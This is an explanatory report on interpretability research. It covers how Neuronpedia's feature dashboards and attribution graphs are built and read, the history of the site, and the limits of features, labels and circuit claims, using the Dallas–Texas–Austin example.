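# Feature dashboards and attribution graphs on Neuronpedia as evidence in interpretability research

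## Features, circuits and the two kinds of claim

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks to explain how they arrive at their outputs. For language models, much of the evidence now comes in two standard formats, both hosted on the website Neuronpedia. A feature dashboard is a web page that summarises one internal component of a model, mainly through examples of text on which the component is active. An attribution graph is an interactive diagram of how the words of a prompt lead, through such components, to one predicted word. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the release of the graph-making code, and anyone can now generate and share a graph for their own prompt.

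Researchers use Neuronpedia's feature dashboards and attribution graphs to support two kinds of claim. Feature claims are about what a feature represents or does, for instance that a particular feature represents Texas. Circuit claims are about the intermediate steps through which a model produces an output.

The usual example of a circuit claim comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". The claim is that its computation passes through "Texas", much as a person would probably recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. But the model might also have been trained on a similar sentence and go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The output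 is identical either way, so only evidence from inside the model can settle the matter.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it writes by predicting one token after another. Most current models are transformers. A transformer keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, for every token position in the text. At the start this vector encodes little more than the token itself. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

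$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

with some rescaling steps left out. Because each layer adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written, and an analyst can ask what each part contributed. At the last position the model turns this sum into a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

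The two components of a layer do different work. Attention moves information between positions. In the Dallas prompt the model makes its prediction at the word "is", so whatever it has worked out at the word "Dallas" has to travel one position to the right, and attention is the only part that can carry it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

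The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to one with several times as many entries. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately; in the simplest version, it sets negative entries to zero. The resulting entries are the model's neurons. The matrix $W_2$ then maps them back to a vector of the original size.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are typically polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, so looking for a "Texas" neuron in a model tends to fail. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

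The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by having concepts share dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, where two concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value means the first concept is present, and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when both are absent. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, this happens once in 10,000 texts. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each concept. A linear decoder, which multiplies $h$ by one constant and adds another, can't recover more than half, however rare the concepts are. Sharing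 a dimension therefore loses little information when concepts are rare, but recovering them takes a nonlinear decoder.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, in which case every neuron responds to both. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with one neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. A neuron that fires on two of the contexts leaves a lower prediction error (about 0.7) than one that fires on only one (about 0.8), so training favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.

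In all these cases the remedy is to look for directions in the model's vector space instead of single neurons. Neuronpedia's users mostly use "feature" to mean a direction or unit inside a model, usually found with a trained auxiliary network, that researchers hope stands for one concept. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses a stricter definition, in which a feature's activity must both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it. By that definition, nothing counts as a feature until someone has tested its effects. In everyday usage, every unit of the auxiliary network is called a feature as soon as training ends, whether or not it stands for anything.

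### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The auxiliary networks all have the same two-step form. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on the open library that produces Neuronpedia's graphs, write it as

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the input vector of activations, and $\tilde h'$ is the network's approximation of a target vector $h'$. The intermediate vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times or more, and each of its entries is one feature. A feature's row in the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines when it is active, its column in the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the output, and the nonlinear function $f$ keeps its value at zero or above. Training reduces the approximation error and keeps the number of active features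 low, typically by penalizing the total activity in $z$. People or language models assign any meanings to the features afterwards, since training does not specify which concepts the features should represent.

The variants differ in what they reproduce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces its own input, representing the activations at one point in the model as a short list of active features. Bricken and colleagues used SAEs to decompose the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and reproduces that layer's output. Because it imitates the layer's computation, researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer affect features in another.

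Transcoders come in two kinds. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes to the output of one MLP layer only. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, so that the reconstruction of a given layer's output adds up contributions from every layer so far. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind attribution graphs, give it as

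$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. The practical difference shows in the graphs. If a model keeps strengthening the same concept over ten layers, PLTs may need ten features to describe it where a CLT can manage with one. CLTs thus give shorter circuits, but they are harder to train.

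An attribution graph is a graph of a replacement model, which is made by replacing all of the original model's MLP layers with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer test model, and the one with the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gave the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded those the model found easy. For any single prompt, they make up the difference with error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

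Some researchers doubt that circuit analysis needs SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 plain MLP neurons account almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, a circuit as compact as the one built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where the neurons' signals are mixed, and needed circuits a hundred times larger. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. The benchmark is a simple grammatical task, so the result doesn't show that features add nothing on other tasks, but it does mean that researchers reporting a circuit should justify their choice of unit.

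### What a feature claim asserts

For the claim that a feature is a Texas feature to hold, three things must be true. The feature fires when the text concerns Texas (sensitivity). It does not fire when the text concerns something else (specificity). When it is active, it has the effect the claim implies, such as making Texan words more likely.

Bricken and colleagues checked all of these for a feature that appeared to detect Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% at high activity, so specificity depends partly on the activation threshold. Sensitivity was weaker. The feature regularly missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature fired instead. As for effects, the feature raised the logits of Arabic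 characters, and predictions of Arabic text got worse when the researchers switched it off.

The Arabic script feature was chosen because it was easy to check. A computer can recognise Arabic characters from their codes and score millions of tokens without human help. No similar test exists for a Texas feature. Whoever makes the claim has to decide whether a text about the Dallas Cowboys or the Mexican–American War counts, and two people who decide differently will get different figures for the same feature.

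Establishing one part of a claim about a feature does not establish the next. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim, from the feature's presence in the activations up to an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes nobody has yet tried. Information can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a feature that fires only on Texas might play no part in producing the answer "Austin".

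### What a circuit claim asserts

Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a subgraph of the model's whole computation, made up of selected components or features (the nodes) and the connections along which information flows between them (the edges). A circuit claim holds only if its steps exist, cause one another as stated, and together account for most of the result.

A circuit claim depends on a feature claim for each of its steps. If the feature labeled "Texas" in a Dallas circuit actually responds to any large American place name, for example, the circuit claim fails regardless of how the features are connected.

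Causation needs separate evidence because features can be active together without one driving the other. Texts that mention Dallas tend to mention Texas too, so a Texas feature is probably active on almost any prompt that mentions Dallas, whatever the question. Its activity alone therefore doesn't show that "Dallas" activates "Texas", or that "Texas" combined with "capital" makes "Austin" more likely.

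Then comes the question of how much of the answer travels this way. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku does perform the two-step reasoning and that it "coexists alongside" a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. "The model goes through Texas" is therefore true of it only in part, and it matters how large the part is. Arora and colleagues use two standard measures for this. Let $m$ be a score for the answer, such as the logit of the right word minus the logit of a wrong one. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit held at its average value, $\bar C$ the model with the circuit itself held at its average, and $\varnothing$ the model with every node held there. Then, averaged over a set of prompts,

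$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness: it gives the full result alone, and nothing remains once it is gone. A shortcut of any strength would push the completeness figure for the Texas route above 0, since the model would still lean towards "Austin" without it. (The completeness score that accompanies attribution graphs is a different quantity with the same name.)

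A circuit claim should also specify the model and the range of prompts it covers. The Dallas example has at least three versions. Lindsey and colleagues traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT. Arora and colleagues traced it in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 23 neurons by hand from 257 candidates and sorted them into six groups that match the earlier ones. Lin's (2025) Neuronpedia blog post, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes the circuit in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, as the chain Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin. The post adds that steering the model's features supports the chain but "doesn't prove" it. The agreement is encouraging, but each version is a separate claim with its own evidence. A graph of one prompt also does not show whether the model finds other capitals in the same way.

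### What the two screens show

Neuronpedia's dashboard for feature 56219 of an SAE at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT is typical. It has two short labels at the top, "mentions of the city of Dallas" and "Dallas, Texas". Language models wrote both, and Lin (2025) concedes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that labels written this way are often inaccurate. Two columns below the labels list output words that the feature promotes or suppresses, with a number for each. The words it promotes most include "Dallas" (2.33), "Texas" (0.84) and "Cowboys" (0.83), while the words it suppresses, such as "Bergmann", have no evident theme and much smaller values. The density figure, 0.002%, is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. It was measured on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from a public text collection, so the feature fired about 60 times in roughly three million tokens. The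 main part of a dashboard is a list of passages from such a sample, with the tokens that activate the feature highlighted and the strongest cases first.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, the page for attribution graphs, opens on the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, with per-layer transcoders. The prompt's tokens run along the bottom, from "Fact" to "is". Dots above each token represent the features active at that position, with early layers low and late layers high, and the candidate next words are at the top. Clicking a dot shows lines to the nodes that feed it and the nodes it feeds. According to Hanna and colleagues, one pane lists these neighbours, another shows a small dashboard for the chosen feature, and a third holds the nodes the user has pinned, which can be grouped into named boxes. A shared link preserves the boxes. Singh (2025), in *An ongoing approach to interpret LLMs*, reproduces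 a shared graph on a slide, with six features in a box marked "Texas".

Other dashboards give reasons to be careful with these two screens, even though both are persuasive at first sight. A CLT feature in Gemma-2-2B also has the label "Dallas", from two different language models, but Neuronpedia gives its density as 2.039%. It therefore fires on about one token in fifty, a thousand times as often as the feature above in the same text collection and more often than people write about Dallas. For another feature of the same model, Neuronpedia shows the labels "general news snippets" and "references to Texas and Texas-related proper nouns or institutions", and the words that this feature suppresses most are "Texas", "Texan" and "Dallas". If the Texan label is right, the feature fires on references to Texas and makes the model less likely to output the word. A third feature, from the transcoder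 set behind the Dallas graph, has three labels on Neuronpedia: Texan organisations and places, "technical terms and jargon", and "Dallas".

The Dallas graph shows a box marked "Texas" with arrows leading in and out. To use the graph as evidence, a reader needs to know which parts of the feature claim the dashboard behind that box supports and which parts of the circuit claim the arrows support.

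## How the shared viewers came about

The feature dashboard grew out of web pages about single neurons, which researchers made first for image models and then for language models. The attribution graph came later, from an interactive viewer that Anthropic built for its own papers. Neuronpedia adopted both, so other people made many of the decisions about what its pages show.

### Pages for single neurons, 2020–2023

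In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a public collection of visualizations for every significant layer and neuron in eight well-known image-recognition models (InfoQ, 2020). A neuron's page showed the dataset images that made the neuron fire most strongly, along with synthetic images.

Each neuron also had its own web address. The announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, explains why with an example. A researcher might say that a certain neuron in the image model InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the model builds it from a wheel detector and a window detector. If the researcher links to all three neurons, anyone can look at them and judge. The links also show which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the researcher means. In this report's terms, the example is a circuit claim that rests on three feature claims, and the images on the pages are mostly evidence about the feature claims.

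Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, brought the idea to language models with a website named Neuroscope, which gave each neuron a page showing the 20 text passages that activated it most. Synthetic examples largely disappeared, because the usual way to make one is to adjust an image in many tiny steps until the neuron responds strongly, and words can't be changed in tiny steps. Max-activating examples, which had been one of several things shown on Microscope, now filled nearly the whole page.

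Automatic labels date from 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, as reported in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A language model then used each explanation to predict where the neuron would be active, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activity. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons had one that scored 0.8 or more. The explanations also covered only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects on the rest of the model. OpenAI published the explanations, the scores and a viewer, and Neuronpedia still offers a version of the labelling method adapted to newer models.

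### The Neuronpedia game

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the roughly 37,000 neurons of GPT-2 Small. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the site began with code and data from OpenAI's explainer project and data from Neuroscope. William Saunders, who co-wrote the explainer, gave informal advice.

Within weeks the site had become a game. Players saw the passages on which a neuron was most active, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one, which the site scored with OpenAI's method. Scoring each one cost about 24 cents, which Lin paid personally at first. Later versions had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin hoped to use the results to train models to explain neurons accurately.

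Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In the early version, players had an advantage because they could see the existing explanations and improve on them. A language model did the scoring, so a high score means that the explanation helped a model predict the neuron's activity.

The larger problem, which early players noticed, was that many neurons were polysemantic. Several researchers suggested SAE features as a better unit, and the site added some while the game was still running.

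### A host for sparse autoencoders

Lin closed the game in early 2024, having concluded that it served only one part of one research question. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024) relaunched the site as a service for researchers who train SAEs. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, set much of the new direction. A set of SAEs can have hundreds of thousands of features even for a model as small as GPT-2 Small, and every research group had to produce, store and label its own pages for them.

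Neuronpedia made its new dashboards with SAE Vis, an open tool in which Callum McDougall had reproduced the dashboards Anthropic published for its own SAEs in 2023. Neuronpedia generated labels using OpenAI's method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4. Lin and Bloom described the results as "not currently amazing".

Neuronpedia added a box where visitors can type any text to see whether a feature fires on it. Lin and Bloom considered such tests crucial for checking a researcher's understanding of a feature, because the top examples can mislead. Every feature also had its own link, as on Microscope, and users could comment on features and collect them in lists. In March 2024 the site opened an API, which lets other programs request its data and run its tools.

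On 31 March 2025 Lin released the site's code so that laboratories could run private copies with their own models. Lin reported that the public data by then exceeded four terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and other units, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion recorded activations. Since players had written only about 10,000 explanations, language models must have written nearly all of the 50 million.

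### The release of 29 May 2025

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs and an interactive viewer for them in March 2025, in a paper by Ameisen and colleagues. Readers could explore the published graphs but couldn't make their own, because the graphs were of Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. Hanna and colleagues note that no public implementation of the algorithm existed when they began work on circuit-tracer. An earlier library could find and draw circuits made of SAE features, but users first had to assemble a dataset of prompts and choose a measure of the model's performance. Circuit-tracer requires only one prompt, which makes graphs much easier to produce.

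The release on 29 May combined work from several groups. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. The viewer came from Anthropic's papers, and the transcoders for Gemma-2-2B came from Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind project. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, connected these components to the site. Anthropic credits Lin as Neuronpedia lead and Curt Tigges as science lead.

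Neuronpedia computes the graph, so a user needs neither code nor a graphics processor, and stores it under a link. It also supplies the automatic labels, which Hanna and colleagues point out are missing when people run circuit-tracer on their own machines. The words that appear when a reader hovers over a node therefore come from Neuronpedia's labelling, not from the tracing method. This is the same kind of labelling that OpenAI began in 2023, and it has the same weaknesses.

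Lin reported that by 13 June users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, and that the site had recently reached a record 100,000 API calls in a day. Neuronpedia also accepted graphs made elsewhere if they followed a file format based on Anthropic's. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, uploaded one for GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uploaded one for a small research model. The site displayed Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku as well. Two graphs that look alike on Neuronpedia may therefore come from different code and different kinds of transcoder.

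In August, Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own implementation of the method, and the replications reproduced many of the original findings, with some important limitations. Several groups getting the method to work with separate code is better evidence for it than more graphs from one library would be. Four teams also shared the work of training and comparing eleven transcoder designs.

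According to the report, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The June figure suggests that interest peaked early, since users made almost 5,000 graphs in about two weeks and then roughly 2,000 in the next eight. Many of these graphs may be first tries that nobody analysed.

The graph page also changed that month. Lin announced that users could now steer features from a graph, and so test a proposed circuit without leaving the page. They could also make graphs for a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with prompts of up to 64 tokens.

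### Growth to late 2026

Neuronpedia added replacement and completeness scores to the graph page only in November 2025, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (2025). These scores measure how much of a graph's influence runs through features and how much through error nodes. Thousands of graphs were already in circulation, so their first readers saw them without the scores. The same update let users regenerate a Gemma-2-2B graph with cross-layer instead of per-layer transcoders, a quick way to see how much the graph depends on that choice. It also added Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model on the site up to then.

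In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced dashboards for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's SAEs and transcoders for ten Gemma 3 models. These have more than 64 million features, about as many as the whole site had ten months before. A new version of circuit-tracer could also work, after a little setup, with any model in Transformers, the standard software library for open models. Users still need transcoders for the model, which are expensive to train.

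Graphs gained a new kind of node in April. The original nodes take the model's attention as given, so they show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why the model attended to "Dallas". *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an extension by OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, that adds triangular nodes for attention. It was available for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Other people had also begun to write software for the graph format. For example, Michael Kenney's circuit-motifs loads any graph that Neuronpedia can display and searches it for recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology.

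Through the rest of 2026, the site's developers put much of their effort into other kinds of display. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences (May), a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models (June) and the Jacobian lens, another method from Anthropic (July). The site still offers dashboards and attribution graphs, but they are now two of several formats.

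On 31 August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, the software that now runs the models behind all of Neuronpedia's live tools, including circuit tracing and steering. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents speed as the engine's main advantage. On the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes over 40 times as much text per second as the Transformers library. It also defines 34 standard points where researchers can read or change a model's activations, with the same names for every model. The shared names matter for claims about features because "layer 9" can mean the activations before or after that layer's MLP, and different software has used different names for these places.

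Lin checked the engine's output for more than 50 models against other interpretability software and found several errors in the other programs. An activation value therefore depends to some extent on the software that computed it. If someone tries to reproduce an old result on Neuronpedia and gets a slightly different number, the software rather than the feature may be the cause.

Neuronpedia began with neurons, and its latest addition is also neurons. In November 2026 the site announced 8.6 million of them from nine models, more than 200 times as many as GPT-2 Small has, along with 1.3 million community explanations. Neurons have regained some standing as a unit of analysis since the site turned to SAEs, partly because of results like Arora and colleagues' on compact neuron circuits.

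In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed more than five terabytes of data and 43 models, up from 11 models in March 2025. The models range from GPT-2 Small to recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The strongest commercial models are missing because outsiders cannot access their activations. The Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs are on the site only because Anthropic published them. Some of the site's round totals seem out of date. For example, its home page offers a search over 50 million features, fewer than Lin counted in March 2025.

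### Funding and maintenance

Neuronpedia had no outside money when it began. By early 2024 it had a year's funding from the Long Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, and Lin was working on it full-time. The site now lists its supporters as Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund, "and others". Most of these are grant-makers or charitable funds, but Anthropic also devised the attribution graph and supplied several of the methods that the site features most prominently. The open code partly offsets this dependence, because anyone can run a copy of the site and check what it computes.

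Decode Research, a small organisation, maintains Neuronpedia and develops SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs. The citation entry that Hanna and colleagues provide for circuit-tracer now lists that code under Decode Research too, so the same organisation maintains software for training the features, tracing the graphs and displaying both.

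## Reading a feature dashboard

Feature 6859 of an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is easy to read. A language model generated its label, "terms related to 'density' in various contexts", from texts that activate the feature. Neuronpedia lists "density", "densities", "denso" and the Chinese word 密度 among the ten words the feature promotes most, along with ρ, the usual symbol for density in physics. The label and the promoted words come from separate calculations, so their agreement is evidence for the label. On many other pages, the panels disagree, or agree only because one was used to produce another.

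### The sample of text

Most of what a dashboard shows depends on a fixed sample of text. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), which extends McDougall's SAE Vis, produces data for Neuronpedia's pages. It runs the model on the sample, applies the SAE or transcoder at the chosen layer, and records how active each feature is at each token. Whoever runs the software chooses the dataset and the number of passages.

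These choices differ between models. The pages for Gemma-2-2B mostly use about three million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. For GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia uses a sample of the same size from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it uses about 122 million tokens (238,145 passages of 512 tokens) from two collections of chatbot conversations. A feature that responds to the way people open a chat could have excellent examples in the Gemma 3 sample and none in the other two, so a difference in top examples between a Gemma 2 feature and a Gemma 3 feature may come from the samples.

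Dashboard passages can also be too short to show that a feature depends on something several paragraphs earlier. The configuration panel for one layer 20 transcoder on Neuronpedia gives the transcoder's context size as 1,024 tokens, but the dashboard's passages have only 128. The panel also gives the exact place in the model where the transcoder reads its input, which a reader needs to reproduce an activation value. On some pages, the panel contains only the words "No Configuration Found".

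### Top activations and the rest of the range

The main panel lists the top passages, and readers can switch between a short snippet and the full passage. The full passage is safer because a snippet may cut off the word that the feature depends on.

If the top passages have something in common, the feature probably responds to it when it is most active. But these passages leave out nearly all of the feature's weaker activations. For example, feature 11060 of the layer 21 transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, labeled "sounds", is active on 4.794% of tokens according to Neuronpedia, or about 150,000 tokens in the sample. Twenty top passages would show roughly one in 7,500 of them.

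Many viewers therefore add examples from lower in a feature's activation range. Hanna and colleagues describe the common procedure, which sorts the feature's activations into quantiles and shows a random selection of texts from each. Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum into 11 equal-width intervals and sampled equally from each.

Quantiles and equal-width intervals give different pictures of the same feature. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, 900 times with a value below 1 and 100 times with a value between 1 and 10. If the viewer sorts these activations into ten quantiles, nine of them contain only values below 1. If it uses ten intervals of equal width, all the values below 1 fall in the first interval. Quantiles are better for seeing how the feature typically behaves, and equal intervals for seeing whether its meaning changes with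 its strength. Hanna and colleagues say the top quantile is usually the most informative. That is reasonable advice for forming a hypothesis, but exceptions to the hypothesis are more likely to appear in lower quantiles.

Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on top examples. Many neurons appear to represent one thing in their top examples but respond to several things at lower activations. When the researchers searched the top 20 examples of every neuron in their model for Arabic script, they found only one example. Yet the neuron whose activity best matched their Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic making up a small part of its activity. Someone who read only the top examples would have had little reason to connect that neuron with Arabic.

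An example with a weak activation may look like a mistake but still fit the hypothesis. For a feature that responded to DNA sequences, all ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA, but many weaker ones failed the researchers' automatic test for DNA. The researchers read a sample of the mismatches and found that the text was DNA in all but two of the cases where the feature had fired. The test had rejected DNA sequences that contained spaces, for example.

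How much weak activations matter depends on the model. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output grows in proportion to its activation, so strong activations matter most. They think the same is likely true of larger models, but concede that there is no "watertight argument" for it.

*Towards Monosemanticity* also reports a test in which one author scored the interpretability of 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. Out of a maximum of 14, the median feature interval scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. Intervals of higher activation fitted the interpretation better than lower ones, possibly because a feature's direction differs slightly from the ideal one, so the feature also responds weakly to other things.

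The scoring sheet works well as a reading procedure. The scorer first forms an interpretation from the promoted words and from examples at every level of activation. They then rate their confidence, how well the strong examples fit, how well the promoted words fit, and how specific the interpretation is. A vague interpretation such as "nouns" loses points even if every example fits it.

### Promoted and suppressed words

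The two columns of output words come from the model's weights alone, without any text. Bricken and colleagues calculate the values for feature $i$ as

$$w_i = d_i\,W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\mathrm{unembed}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ maps it from the MLP's neurons to the residual stream. The factors $\pi$ and $L$ approximate the rescaling the model applies before its output, and $W_{\mathrm{unembed}}$ turns the result into one number per token in the vocabulary. Features that write directly to the residual stream, such as those of a transcoder, don't need $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. Only differences between the numbers affect the model's probabilities, so the researchers shift them so that each feature's median is zero. A dashboard shows the ten highest and ten lowest numbers.

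In a one-layer model, these numbers come close to the feature's whole effect on the output. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and a feature at layer 8 can also act through the 17 layers after it. Those indirect effects are not included in the calculation, so the lists are more informative for features in late layers. An early feature with a meaningless list may still have a clear effect.

Even in a one-layer model, the numbers can overstate a feature's effect on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues list three possible reasons: the feature's activations may be too small for the weights to matter, other features may already have made the promoted words very unlikely, or the approximation of the rescaling may be poor. They ruled these out for their own features by switching each feature off and measuring how the predictions changed. A Neuronpedia reader can't rule them out from the two columns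 alone.

A word can also have a large number without meaning anything. Feature 13710 of the layer 20 transcoder promotes "Efq" most, at 1.43, followed by "uſed", "raiſ" and "Majefty". These look like scraps of old books, in which scanning software often misreads the long s as an f. Feature 14110 of the same transcoder also has "Efq", "Majefty" and "myſelf" in its top ten on Neuronpedia, although the two features have no obvious connection. The top word for a feature labeled "cities" is "Nairobi", at only 0.91. Bricken and colleagues left extremely rare tokens out of their analysis, but Neuronpedia's lists evidently include some.

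A better sign is a group of related words that stands apart from the rest of the vocabulary. When the researchers plotted all the values for their Arabic feature, most tokens formed a large hump around zero, and Arabic characters formed a small separate hump on the far right. They attributed much of the spread in the large hump to interference between features that share dimensions. Most suppressed words probably result from this interference. The density feature's suppressed words include "falcon", "elm" and "serviceWorker", and it would be a mistake to build a theory on them.

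### Density and the activation histogram

A feature's density and activation histogram don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The density is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, however weakly. The histogram shows how often each activation strength occurs, so a reader can see how small a part of the range the top examples cover.

The "sounds" feature fires on about one token in 21 and the "Dallas" feature on one in 50, both too often for their labels. The "sounds" label might describe that feature's strongest activations, but not all of them. Even the "density" feature, at 0.216%, fires on about one token in 460, which is probably more often than the Pile mentions density. A high firing rate doesn't refute a label if the extra activations are weak, and the histogram helps readers judge whether they are.

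Very low densities are also a warning sign. Of the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. They could interpret almost none of the very rare features and think that such features are artefacts of training the SAE.

Neuronpedia rounds densities to three decimal places, which hides some of these differences. For example, it lists a density of 0.000% for one SAE feature at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, which could mean anywhere from zero to about 600 activations in a sample of 122 million tokens. The page still gives the feature a specific label, "managed dashboard projects", while the words it promotes include "VIDED", "tidy" and the German "ihren".

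### Live testing and similar features

The test field is the only panel that isn't limited to the sample, because it accepts any text. *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to its dashboards, recommends it for checking theories about a feature, and it is especially good for finding exceptions. To check a "cities" feature, for example, a researcher might enter a sentence about London, then replace "London" with "the Thames" or "England". If the feature fires equally on all three, the label is too narrow.

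*Announcing Neuronpedia* described this as "a weak form of red teaming", meaning a deliberate attempt to prove an interpretation wrong. It is weak partly because people mostly try texts they already have in mind. A few successful tests don't establish how often the interpretation misses or gives false alarms. Measuring those rates requires many texts chosen in advance. The test also shows only what activates the feature, not how the feature affects the output.

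Another panel lists the features with the highest cosine similarity to the current one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Several features often share one concept, as the Arabic features do, and the list helps a reader find them. But features with similar directions can fire on different texts, so the reader has to open their pages to compare them.

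People can also embed a dashboard in their own web page and choose which panels to include. An embedded dashboard may lack the plots or the test field, so it is worth following the link to the full page.

### Labels from activating texts

The label at the top of the page is usually a language model's summary of other parts of the page. Neuronpedia's older method, oai_token-act-pair, follows one that Bills, Cammarata and co-authors at OpenAI published in May 2023. The software takes the texts that activate the feature most, splits them into tokens, and pairs each token with its activation value. It then prompts a language model to describe what the feature responds to.

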